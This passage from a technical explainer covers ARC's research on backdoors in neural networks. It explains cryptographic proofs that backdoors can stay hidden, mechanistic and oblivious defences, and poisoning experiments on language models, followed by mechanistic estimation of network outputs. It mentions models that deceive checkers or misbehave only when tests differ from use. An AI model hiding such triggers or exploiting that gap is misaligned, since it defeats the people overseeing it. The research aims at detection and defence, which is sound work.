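- f* uses the punctured key and stores the opposite output for x*.

The first two programs compute the same function, so obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. The last two differ only in one stored bit. Anyone who could tell which bit was correct could predict C_K(x*) from the punctured key, which is impossible in polynomial time. An efficient defender therefore can't do meaningfully better than guessing at distinguishing f from f*, even when given the trigger.

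The difficulty is purely computational. Here ε is only 2⁻ⁿ, while the VC dimension of these circuits grows polynomially with n, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. Since circuits can express roughly what neural networks can, the theorem rules out an efficient detector that works for every possible network, but it doesn't show that training produces networks on which efficient detection fails. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that backdoors built with indistinguishability obfuscation remain far from practical. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense.

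### Looking at how a decision tree reaches its answer

If the function is a decision tree, the defender can use a much quicker method. The tree tests one input bit at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and no tree in the class has more than s leaves. The defender counts the different bits the tree tests on the given input. If there are k of them, a random input reaches the same leaf with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and the defender rejects the given input if this probability is at most δ/s.

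This works because x* reaches leaves with different answers in the original and backdoored trees, so the trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. If the trees test k and k* bits on x*, such inputs have a total probability of at least 2^−(k + k*), which can't exceed ε. So when ε is below (δ/s)², at least one of the two leaves has a probability below δ/s. A random input reaches a leaf that rare in the original tree with probability at most δ, so the rare leaf is almost always in the backdoored tree. With 1,000 leaves and δ = 1 per cent, the defender rejects any input on which the tree tests 17 or more bits.

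This check takes about as long as running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call it a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its answer. It is a small, provable case of what ARC wants from anomaly detection, with the rare leaf as the unusual mechanism. They had few examples of mechanistic defences, but they think such defences may work better than retraining against deception, since a detector might recognise the mechanism a model uses to detect that it is in training.

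Thomas Read found an obstacle to extending the method to formulas made of AND and OR gates. One might hope that the trigger would give at least one gate an unusual combination of inputs. With four inputs, Read's backdoored formula is

(((x₁ OR x₄x₂)x₂) OR x₄x₃)x₃

where writing two terms side by side means AND. The original is simply x₄x₃. The two differ only on the input 1110, but on random inputs every gate receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. This remains true for longer versions, in which the trigger is as rare as any single input can be. Rewriting the formula as x₁x₂x₃ OR x₄x₃ exposes the extra term, so a detector may have to find the right way to express a computation before it can recognise what is unusual.

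### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone seeing them. Its simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, one picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the results. There is at least a 55 per cent chance that all three answers are right, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum. The program's direct answer for x + y hardly matters, because the method doesn't use it.

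Goldwasser and colleagues give similar methods for tasks where the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial function, or one from a class that includes shallow decision trees. The methods only query the model, so obfuscated weights make no difference. The attacker may even choose the input, which Christiano and colleagues' game forbids. But the defender has to know what kind of function the correct answers follow, and nobody knows this for whether a diamond is safe. The methods also aim only for answers that are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model has a backdoor, so they might still give the wrong answer about a rare theft.

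### Which assumptions the results need

The results for unlimited time, efficient learning and decision trees need no cryptographic assumption. The results about hiding do.

| What can stay hidden | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A backdoor in any model, from someone who can only query it | Digital signatures are secure |
| A backdoor in a model that uses random Fourier features, from someone with the weights | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard |
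| A backdoor in a random network with one hidden layer, from someone with the weights | It is hard to find a fully connected group of points planted in a random graph |
| A trigger in a circuit, from someone with both the circuit and the trigger | One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

In October 2026, AI systems refuted a well-known hardness assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. The hypothesis was that this takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic need only

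2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than n, but faster than n^0.99, so the algorithms are still far from polynomial time.

None of the assumptions in the table depends on the refuted hypothesis. They require that no polynomial-time attack succeeds, and the new algorithms take much longer than polynomial time. Reversing a one-way function by turning it into a 3-SAT problem usually adds many variables for the intermediate steps, so trying every possible input would often be faster. The best-known construction of indistinguishability obfuscation, by Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021), has a somewhat stronger requirement that the problems it relies on resist attacks taking 2^(nᶜ) steps for some c above zero. This is still compatible with the new algorithms. The speed-up also has little practical effect so far. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026)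 calculates that the running time guaranteed by one of OpenAI's proofs beats trying every assignment only when the number of variables and conditions exceeds about 2 to the power of a billion.

Progress on lattice problems matters more directly for the second row of the table. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports on four lattice papers that Anthropic released on 30 November. One describes how a future quantum computer could attack lattice-based encryption standards, but the attack would take an impossibly large number of operations. The other three support the security of such systems. If any of these assumptions failed, the corresponding proof that a backdoor can stay hidden would fail too, but this wouldn't by itself provide a way to detect the backdoor.

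### Watching the weights form

ARC responds to obfuscation with Winer's plan to record structure while the network trains. Winer accepts that adversarial obfuscation would make analyzing the finished weights hopeless in the worst case, and thinks that building detectors an adversary can't defeat requires monitoring training. *Can reasoning from the weights match sampling?* discusses a formal version in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside training.

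The circuit theorem shows why this could help. The attacker had the full key K when making f*. A defender who also had K could compute C_K(x*) and compare it with the output of the function received. The two would agree for f and disagree for f*, so the defender could tell the functions apart despite the obfuscation. Christiano and colleagues hope that the history of training could play the same role as K. The Alignment Research Center has proposed a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's whole computation.

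However, a record of training is not always enough. In the 2022 construction for random Fourier features, the backdoor stays undetectable even after the company reveals the training data and the random numbers. The company follows the prescribed method, so anyone with the data and the numbers could reproduce the whole training run, and a record of every step would add nothing. The backdoor is in the numbers from the start, so the record would have to include how the company chose them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the numbers, or that several parties could generate them together. This problem matters mainly when an outsider or a saboteur controls the training, because a developer who draws the numbers honestly is very unlikely to get a backdoor by chance.

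Backdoors that enter through training data are harder to hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can convey the rule for recognising triggers only through the labels on training examples. Training can install this rule only if it can be learned from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by repeating the training procedure.

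Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's recovery rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem. A cryptographic secret would therefore have to enter the model some other way, such as through the random numbers, direct changes to the weights or specially designed training inputs. A complete record could cover all of these. But the defender in Kaneko's theorem needs labelled examples of the trigger, and a model that behaves perfectly throughout training would provide none.

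Gradient descent also has no equivalent of K. The attacker in the circuit theorem starts with a simple circuit and then obfuscates it, so a readable version exists at the start. A trained network's mechanism may instead develop through millions of small changes, with every intermediate version as hard to interpret as the last. Winer suspects that watching a network form is closely related to finding a short description of the process that produced it, but says ARC does not fully understand the connection.

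## Can reasoning from the weights match sampling?

Before 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no standard for deciding when an estimate based on a network's structure was good enough. Its goal now is to estimate the average output from the weights at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. Eric Neyman, who announced the goal for ARC, wrote that progress in 2025 was the fastest he had seen since 2022. A physicist who spent two weeks at ARC had found it hard to turn the problem of eliciting latent knowledge into experiments, but described the new problems as "astonishingly concrete" in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). Many of them were combinatorics problems.

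Suppose a slow, careful checker returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The checker's average verdict over a range of inputs is then the probability of catastrophe on those inputs. Developers could search for inputs that raise this probability and train the model to lower it. But if catastrophes are rare, sampling is far too slow to estimate it. In Neyman's example, the checker returns 1 only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ samples to see one. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each from about a million samples and multiply the results. ARC has a separate plan for models that deceive the checker, based on mechanistic anomaly detection.

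### What "mechanistic" means

ARC calls the estimates it wants mechanistic, but has no formal definition of the word. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the structure of a computation, while sampling infers it from examples. The working rule of ARC's Mike Winer is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to the parts of a network, so if two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator must not conclude from this that they are correlated in general.

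Christiano and colleagues placed the same restriction on what they called deductive estimators. If a network returns 1 on 100 random inputs, sampling estimates its average output as 1, while a mechanistic estimator corrects its guess for those 100 inputs only. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects that a short explanation exists, but the estimator can't return 1 until it receives that explanation.

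Winer illustrates the difference with the Liouville function λ. It is +1 for whole numbers with an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 for the others. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the first N = 2³⁰ numbers, about 1.07 billion:

S = (λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(N)) / N

Both estimators compute λ for m of these numbers and add up the values.

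sampling estimate = (sum of the m values) / m

mechanistic estimate = (sum of the m values) / 2³⁰

The mechanistic estimator presumes that λ is +1 half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. Its estimate for every unchecked number therefore stays at 0, and finding a value of −1 lowers its estimate of S by only 1/2³⁰. The m numbers can be chosen at random, as long as their values aren't used to estimate λ at the rest.

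If λ behaves like a series of coin tosses and m is a million, the typical error is about 0.001 for sampling and 0.00003 for the mechanistic estimate. Almost all of this advantage comes from the default guess, since answering 0 without checking any numbers would be nearly as accurate. But a wrong default would produce a large error. If λ were +1 for 60 per cent of numbers, S would be 0.2. Sampling would soon give an estimate close to that, while the mechanistic estimate would be about 0.0002.

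The Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Claude in November 2026, supports the default guess for S. As *Higher uniformity of bounded multiplicative functions* explains, the hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on how fast the sum of λ can grow. For every δ > 0 there is a constant C such that, for all X,

|λ(1) + … + λ(X)| ≤ C × X^(1/2 + δ)

The sum of X coin tosses, each counted as +1 or −1, is typically about X^(1/2) in size, so the values of λ cancel almost as well as coin tosses do. If the mechanistic estimator checks the numbers from 1 to m, its error is the sum of the remaining values divided by N. The theorem guarantees that this error becomes small as N grows, but without a value for C, it gives no numerical bound on the error at N = 2³⁰.

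Before Alpöge's proof, Winer wrote that the independence of the values would also follow from the Riemann hypothesis. This goes too far, because the hypothesis limits only sums of single values. Independence would also require products of values at different places to average out. Chowla's conjecture states that, for any distinct fixed shifts h₁, …, hₖ, the average of

λ(n + h₁) × λ(n + h₂) × … × λ(n + hₖ)

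over n up to X tends to 0 as X grows. According to *The Chowla conjecture and Landau-Siegel zeroes*, this was still open in 2025. Even the claim that neighbouring numbers have the same sign half the time had no proof. A result from 1985 guarantees only that they agree at least about a third of the time. Tao (2016), in *The logarithmically averaged Chowla and Elliott conjectures for two-point correlations*, proved a version for pairs in which each n counts with weight 1/n.

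Strict independence is impossible because λ(ab) = λ(a)λ(b), so two values can determine a third. ARC claims only that when a presumption of independence fails, some heuristic argument reveals the failure, and that the estimator could use this argument as advice.

Winer also connects the rule to deceptive alignment. Many neurons together can produce deception that no single neuron could, so studying them one at a time would miss it. He wants to divide a network into pieces that are simple and unable to "conspire", meaning that they are independent of one another. Many of ARC's estimators add up terms that are presumed to be uncorrelated.

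### The principle in symbols

The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do as well as sampling. Let M be a network architecture and θ its weights. The network M_θ takes two strings of random bits, an input x and a context c. The estimator G_M takes the weights θ, the advice π, the context c and a tolerance ε.

The principle states that every architecture M has an estimator G_M such that, for all weights θ, there is some advice π, no longer than a constant multiple of the length of θ, that meets three conditions for every ε > 0:

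- G_M runs in time O(Time(M_θ) / ε²).
- E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
- G_M is mechanistic.

Here E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and inputs, and Var_x is the variance over inputs. Sampling 1/ε² inputs takes 1/ε² runs of the network and gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance. With ε = 0.01, the estimator has to match the accuracy of 10,000 samples in roughly the time those samples would take.

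Sampling meets the first two conditions, on average over its random draws, so the conjecture would be trivial without the third. That condition depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC hasn't defined. Neyman acknowledges that the statement isn't fully formal, but thinks ARC's researchers have clear enough views about what counts as mechanistic for the conjecture to guide their work.

The context c prevents the estimator from simply copying its answer from the advice. ARC's first version had no c, so the advice could include the network's average output. With a context, each c has its own average, and c is random and unrelated to the advice. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ averages, far too many to list in the advice. The advice has to contain something that helps with most of them, such as a description of how the network works.

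Neyman requires accuracy only on average over c, because the network might run c as a computer program on x. To be accurate for every c, the estimator would then have to analyse the worst possible program with no advice about it.

Setting ε = 1 and changing the network removes the tolerance. Let M′ run the original network M on m random inputs and return the average output. Its variance is m times smaller and its running time m times longer, so matching one run of M′ is the same as matching m samples of M. This version is not quite equivalent to the original, because one estimator has to work for every m. M′ can also be a more sophisticated sampling method that takes its random choices as input, which extends the principle to such methods.

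In another special case, M is a general-purpose computer and θ is any program, stopped after a million steps. An estimator that solved this case would solve all the others, because any network can be written as a program. Neyman also considers putting the program in c and giving no advice. The estimator would then have to approach the right answer for every program as its running time increased, so it would probably have to search for structure on its own. Christiano goes further in *Returning to ARC*, writing that ARC believes mechanistic estimates improve faster with computing time than the best empirical method does, for all problems.

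### An explanation that grows with the network

The principle states only that good advice exists, which is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The seed determines the initial weights and the random choices of training examples. An explaining algorithm A uses the same seed to produce advice A(s), in at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error condition becomes an average over seeds as well as contexts:

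E_{c,s}[(G_M(T(s), A(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]]

Since A has the seed, it can follow every step of training and record structure as it enters the weights, before anything can obfuscate it. If this takes as long as training, it doubles the compute required, which Neyman considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. If T and A both have unlimited time, T can choose the worst weights and A can choose the best advice, which gives the original principle again.

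If A and G_M meet the error condition, the estimates are accurate on average over training runs, even if G_M can't verify the advice. Some true advice can't be verified quickly. Suppose θ has 1,000 bits, and each possible θ gives an unrelated random function that assigns 0 or 1 to every 20-bit input. A typical function returns 1 for about half of the million or so inputs. If training searches all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions for the one with the highest average, that average will be about 0.518. Nothing in the winning function's structure explains its high average. A has access to the search and can report it, but G_M has to rely on the report without checking it.

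Without that report, G_M would estimate 0.5, and about 750 samples would do equally well. ARC could require verifiable advice if it let G_M run |θ| times longer, where |θ| is the length of the weights. In this example, 750 × 1,000 runs would cover most of the inputs directly. Neyman doesn't expect that much extra computation to be practical. But unverified advice is only as reliable as A, the algorithm that produces it, so anyone who tampered with A could mislead the estimator.

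### Why the principle might be true

Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits has an average output of 0.49, but a simple heuristic argument gives 0.5. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, the no-coincidence principle implies that some structure explains it, and the advice can describe that structure.

The circuit may use the same signal in several places, as in the earlier circuit, where two gates depended on s. Once the advice identifies the shared signal, the estimator can correct its estimate without running the circuit.

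Or perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and the circuit happens to return 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. Given advice that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, the estimator can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it can count the rest as half 0s and half 1s. Its typical error is then about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random samples.

The gain in this last case is modest because the remaining unknowns really are random. ARC therefore conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general. It expects them to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

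Neyman cites a similar principle from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that someone who knows why a method does worse than a random one should be able to use that knowledge to design a better method without randomness. *The Power of Noise* argues that randomness is useful in its own right, partly because it protects against the worst case. This argument is less of a problem for ARC than for Yudkowsky, since Winer's rule permits random choices. But sampling needs no explanation of the function to be accurate, while a mechanistic estimator with poor advice can be badly wrong.

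### Reasons for doubt

Matching sampling is a weak standard for very rare events. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ and the estimator has time for a million runs, so ε² = 10⁻⁶. The variance is also about 10⁻¹⁸, so the principle allows a squared error of 10⁻²⁴, or an error of 10⁻¹², which is a million times the probability. An estimator that always returned 0 would meet this standard. ARC's safety plan therefore depends on beating sampling by a wide margin, which the principle doesn't guarantee.

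*Where did D go?* (2026) objects that the principle leaves out part of the problem that motivated it. ARC's plan includes a search for the distribution D of inputs most likely to cause a catastrophe, but the formal statement assumes uniformly random inputs. A harmful model might exploit a difference between testing and use, such as sensors that report four significant figures in use but only three in tests. Neyman answers that M_θ can include a generator that turns random bits into realistic inputs. *Where did D go?* replies that this only moves the problem into the parameters.

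The principle is meant to hold for all parameters, so if true it would cover any generator that developers could build. It would not help with conditions they failed to anticipate. Some inputs are also infeasible to generate. Neyman gives the example of a model that misbehaves when given the factors of a particular 2,048-bit number that nobody can factor.

Winer would learn the distribution of real inputs from samples. He argues that only the network needs a mechanistic analysis, because training may have optimised it to fool people, while nature has not been optimised in this way. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance but an unknown average, one can estimate the average from T samples and then calculate the network's expected output. The squared error still shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but it is smaller than the error from running the network on the same samples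 and averaging the outputs.

It is also unclear how to describe the structure of a trained network. One idea is to give the estimator, as advice, a shorter program that quickly reconstructs the weights. ARC would need an estimator that works without advice whenever no such program exists, and could then apply it to the shorter program. This assumes that any structure capable of misleading an estimator also makes the weights compressible. Even if that is true, finding the shorter program during training may take too long. Christiano thinks there is a less than 50 per cent chance that explanations are not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain.

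### Random half-spaces

ARC began with problems that have no trained weights, and so need no advice. In one, the estimator receives k random vectors v₁, …, vₖ in n dimensions and must estimate the probability that another random vector x has a non-negative dot product with all of them. This is also the probability that all k neurons in a random one-layer ReLU network are active on input x.

Let hₜ(x) be 1 if x is on the correct side of the t-th division and 0 otherwise. The required probability is the average of the product h₁(x)h₂(x)…hₖ(x). This function is too complicated to store exactly, so ARC's algorithm builds a polynomial approximation to it, one vector at a time:

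1. Start with the constant polynomial P₀ = 1.
2. For each t from 1 to k, multiply Pₜ₋₁ by hₜ, and let Pₜ be the polynomial of degree at most d that is closest to the result in average squared error.
3. Return the exact average of Pₖ.

Two vectors of length 1 are enough to show how this works. Let x follow a bell curve in n dimensions, which gives the same answer because only its direction matters. With d = 1, the best approximation to h₁ is

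P₁(x) = 1/2 + (v₁·x)/√(2π)

Multiplying by h₂ and taking the average gives 1/4 + ρ/(2π), where ρ = v₁·v₂. The exact probability is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). If ρ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.3296 and the true value is 0.3333, while treating the two conditions as independent gives 0.25. The approximation is better when the vectors are close to perpendicular, as random vectors in many dimensions usually are. In 100 dimensions, ρ is typically about 0.1, which gives an error of about 0.00003. Sampling would need more than 200 million inputs to match that accuracy.

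Errors can build up over many vectors, so the algorithm uses a higher-degree polynomial when it has more time. It chooses the largest degree d for which n^d ≤ 1/ε². To compete with a million samples in 100 dimensions, it uses d = 3, which gives a polynomial with about 177,000 coefficients. Finding the best polynomial by ordinary regression would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow. ARC reduced this to about 1/ε² by using Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when x follows a bell curve. The algorithm is competitive with sampling both in theory and in practice.

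ARC believes it can also handle vectors drawn from some bell curves that favour one direction, but in 2025 it had no solution for arbitrary covariances. It also had none for vectors produced by a learning algorithm, a case that might require advice.

### Random 3-SAT and permanents

In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extended the method to other problems of the form

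E_x[F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(cₖ, x)]

where c₁, …, cₖ are random and F is a simple function.

| Problem | Each cᵢ | x | F(cᵢ, x) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces | A random vector | A random vector | 1 if cᵢ·x ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | Roughly matches or beats sampling |
| 3-SAT | A random condition on three true-or-false variables | A random assignment of true and false | 1 if x satisfies the condition, otherwise 0 | Roughly matches or beats sampling |
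| Permanent | A row of random 0s and 1s | A random permutation of the columns | The entry that x selects from the row | Further behind sampling |

"Roughly" here means up to logarithmic factors. For 3-SAT, the average is the proportion of assignments that satisfy every condition. A random assignment satisfies each condition with probability 7/8, so assuming independence gives 49/64, or about 0.766, for two conditions. But "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "not x₁ or x₄ or x₅" can't both fail, because the first fails only if x₁ is false and the second only if x₁ is true. The correct probability that both hold is 1 − 1/8 − 1/8 = 0.75. An estimator has to track many such connections without its computation growing exponentially.

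ARC's method alternates between two steps. The deduction step multiplies the current approximation by the next factor. The projection step simplifies the result, keeping the parts most likely to affect the final average. The estimator doesn't need to process the later factors because it has the distribution they come from. ARC uses linear algebra to find which parts matter most on average over that distribution. This calculation is practical when the distribution is symmetric enough, as in the half-space and 3-SAT problems.

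Permanents have a kind of symmetry that doesn't quite fit the same framework. They are easy to estimate if every entry of the matrix is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The terms of the permanent then average zero and are uncorrelated, so the estimator can sum the terms it has time to compute and treat the rest as zero, as in the Liouville example. With entries of 0 and 1, the terms are correlated, so this shortcut doesn't work.

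## How accurate are such estimates for networks with random weights?

Every neural network begins training with random weights, so ARC is trying to match sampling on such networks before it attempts trained ones.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with L hidden layers and n neurons in every layer. Most of the networks use ReLU. Each weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The estimator receives the weights of one network and must estimate its average output over random inputs, whose n components each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For a fixed depth, running the network once takes about n² arithmetic operations, so sampling needs about n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε².

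### Passing a distribution through the network

Cumulant propagation never runs the network on an input. It starts from the distribution of inputs and works out an approximate description of the activations at each layer in turn. The description is a list of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how several quantities vary together beyond what the lower orders account for. Writing κ for a cumulant and E for an average:

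E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X,Y)

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y,Z) + κ(Y)κ(X,Z) + κ(Z)κ(X,Y) + κ(X,Y,Z)

There is one term for each way of dividing the quantities into groups, and the same rule defines the higher orders.

For a bell curve, every cumulant above the second order is zero. A joint cumulant is also zero if some of its quantities are independent of the rest, so setting an unknown cumulant to zero is a form of the presumption of independence. In 2022, ARC introduced the method on this basis for circuits that add and multiply.

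Multiplying activations by a weight matrix W changes their cumulants according to exact rules. If the activations have averages μ and covariance matrix Σ, the results have averages Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. The rule for third-order cumulants uses three copies of W, the rule for fourth-order cumulants uses four, and so on. New errors therefore arise only at the nonlinear function.

Suppose a neuron adds 0.6 times one activation to 0.8 times another. The activations are uncorrelated, with averages 1 and 0.5 and variance 1 each. The neuron's input then has average 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. A covariance of 0.5 between the activations would raise the variance to 1.48.

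If the neuron's input follows a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s, then after ReLU

average = m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s)

average square = (m² + s²) Φ(m/s) + m s φ(m/s)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below t, and φ(t) is the height of the curve at t. With m = s = 1, the average is 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083. The average square is 1.925, so the variance is about 0.75. ReLU raises the average and reduces the spread by setting negative values to zero.

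If the input doesn't follow a bell curve, its third cumulant κ₃ supplies the first correction to the average:

−κ₃ m φ(m/s) / (6s³)

For example, an exponential distribution with average 1 also has variance 1, so the uncorrected estimate is still 1.083. But an exponential quantity is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the true average is 1. The distribution's third cumulant is 2, which gives a correction of −0.081 and an estimate of 1.003.

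Adding more corrections doesn't always help. In this example the fourth cumulant contributes nothing, and the fifth raises the estimate to 1.099, which is worse than no correction. The method works better in wide networks because each neuron's input is a sum of many activations. If the input here were the sum of 100 independent exponential random variables, rescaled and shifted to have mean 1 and variance 1, the third cumulant would change the estimate by only −0.008 and the fifth by 0.0001.

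### Choosing the highest order

Wu and colleagues keep cumulants up to some order K and ignore almost all higher ones. The number of cumulants grows quickly with the order. At width 256, there are about 17 million entries of order three and 4.3 billion of order four, although many are duplicates. For a network of width n, the basic algorithm takes about n^(K+1) operations and has a squared error of about 1/n^K.

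The algorithm needs two adjustments to achieve that error. The first concerns cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. The algorithm approximates the covariance of two neurons after ReLU by multiplying their covariance before ReLU by Φ(m/s) for each neuron. For two different neurons with m = s = 1 and a covariance of 0.1, this gives 0.0708, close to the true 0.0711. For a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, the same rule gives 0.71 instead of 0.75. Variances don't shrink as the network gets wider, unlike covariances between different neurons, so this error would persist at any width. The algorithm therefore computes variances separately and treats repeated neurons in higher-order cumulants similarly.

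The second adjustment is that when K is odd, the algorithm also keeps a single number that summarises part of order K + 1. For example, with K = 1 it tracks the average variance as well as the individual averages. When Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments, the error no longer fell with width and the method performed worse than sampling.

For K of three or more, a factorised version stores the highest-order cumulants as combinations of smaller arrays, which gives the same estimates about n times faster in wide networks. At order three, each ReLU layer adds a new contribution, which the algorithm can store as a few matrices and carry through the later layers. The number of contributions grows with depth, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the depth.

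Wu and colleagues prove two results for networks of fixed depth whose nonlinear functions are polynomials. As the width n grows,

- the basic algorithm achieves a squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²);
- the factorised algorithm achieves it in time O(n/ε²), provided that ε² = O(1/n²).

The errors are averages over random weights. The basic algorithm is about as fast as sampling, and the factorised one is faster by a factor of n. Because of the condition on ε, this advantage applies only when the user wants a fairly accurate answer. At width 256, that means an answer at least roughly as accurate as one from 65,536 samples, ignoring constant factors.

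The formulas follow from the choice of K. To guarantee an error of ε², the algorithm uses the smallest K for which 1/n^K is at most ε². If ε² is just below 1/n², K must be 3, so the basic version takes about n⁴ operations, or n²/ε², and the factorised version takes about n³, or n/ε².

ReLU isn't a polynomial, so the theorems don't cover the networks in most of the experiments. Wu and colleagues expect they could extend the proofs with more work.

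### Results at width 256

The tests used five random networks of each size and about 17 billion samples per network to measure the true averages. With one hidden layer, cumulant propagation is exact. With two, the factorised versions had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling for the same number of operations. With four, their squared error was about 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Networks with other nonlinear functions, GELU and tanh, gave similar results.

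A sampling method, which spreads the inputs more evenly than chance would, reduced the error of ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. This is much less than the gain from cumulant propagation in the shallow networks.

The advantage was generally smaller when measured by actual running time. Cumulant propagation still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but it spent most of its time on a small fraction of the operations, which the researchers had not programmed efficiently.

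Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most

c_K (L/n)^K

where c_K depends only on K. Their measurements roughly fit this. At K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply the bound by 8, and doubling the width as well would cancel the increase. Sampling has no such problem, because its relative error doesn't grow with depth. For any fixed depth, cumulant propagation should win once the network is wide enough, but in deep, narrow networks it can do badly, and a higher K can make the estimate worse.

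### Rare outputs and a training test

To test estimates of small probabilities, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, and compared the factorised algorithm at K = 3 with sampling 5,695 random inputs, which took a similar number of operations.

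Sampling is of little use when the probability is far below one in 5,695. If the probability is a hundred times lower, or around two in a million, sampling usually returns 0, but about once in a hundred attempts it finds a single case and gives an answer a hundred times too high. Its typical error is then about 10 times the true probability, so always answering 0 would be better. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30 per cent at such probabilities, and it remained the best method until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

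One alternative used samples to estimate the average and variance of the last neuron's input, then assumed the input followed a bell curve. It did worse because it ignored the third cumulant, which affects how heavy the upper tail is. Also estimating the third cumulant from samples helped, but was less accurate than deriving it from the weights. At the smallest probabilities, no method was much better than answering 0. These results are for tail probabilities in random networks, which are easier to estimate than the probabilities of rare outputs from trained language models.

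The estimates can also guide training, because gradient descent can use an estimated loss in place of a sampled one. Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, both with four hidden layers. They treated the two as one larger network and used covariance propagation (K = 2) to estimate the loss. For a teacher output A and a student output B, the average squared difference is

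E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A,B)

The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on 36 random inputs per step, which took a similar number of operations. One possible reason is that the student's weights stop being random as it trains. Another is that sampling errors vary between steps and partly cancel, while an error in the mechanistic estimate can push training in the same direction at every step.

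### A contest on deeper networks

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited outsiders to improve on these algorithms. ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods "break down as the depth grows". It strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic, but participants could use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd multiplied each entry's squared error on the last layer by the share of the computing budget it used, so lower scores were better. Using less than a tenth of the budget brought no further benefit.

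| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Depth ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

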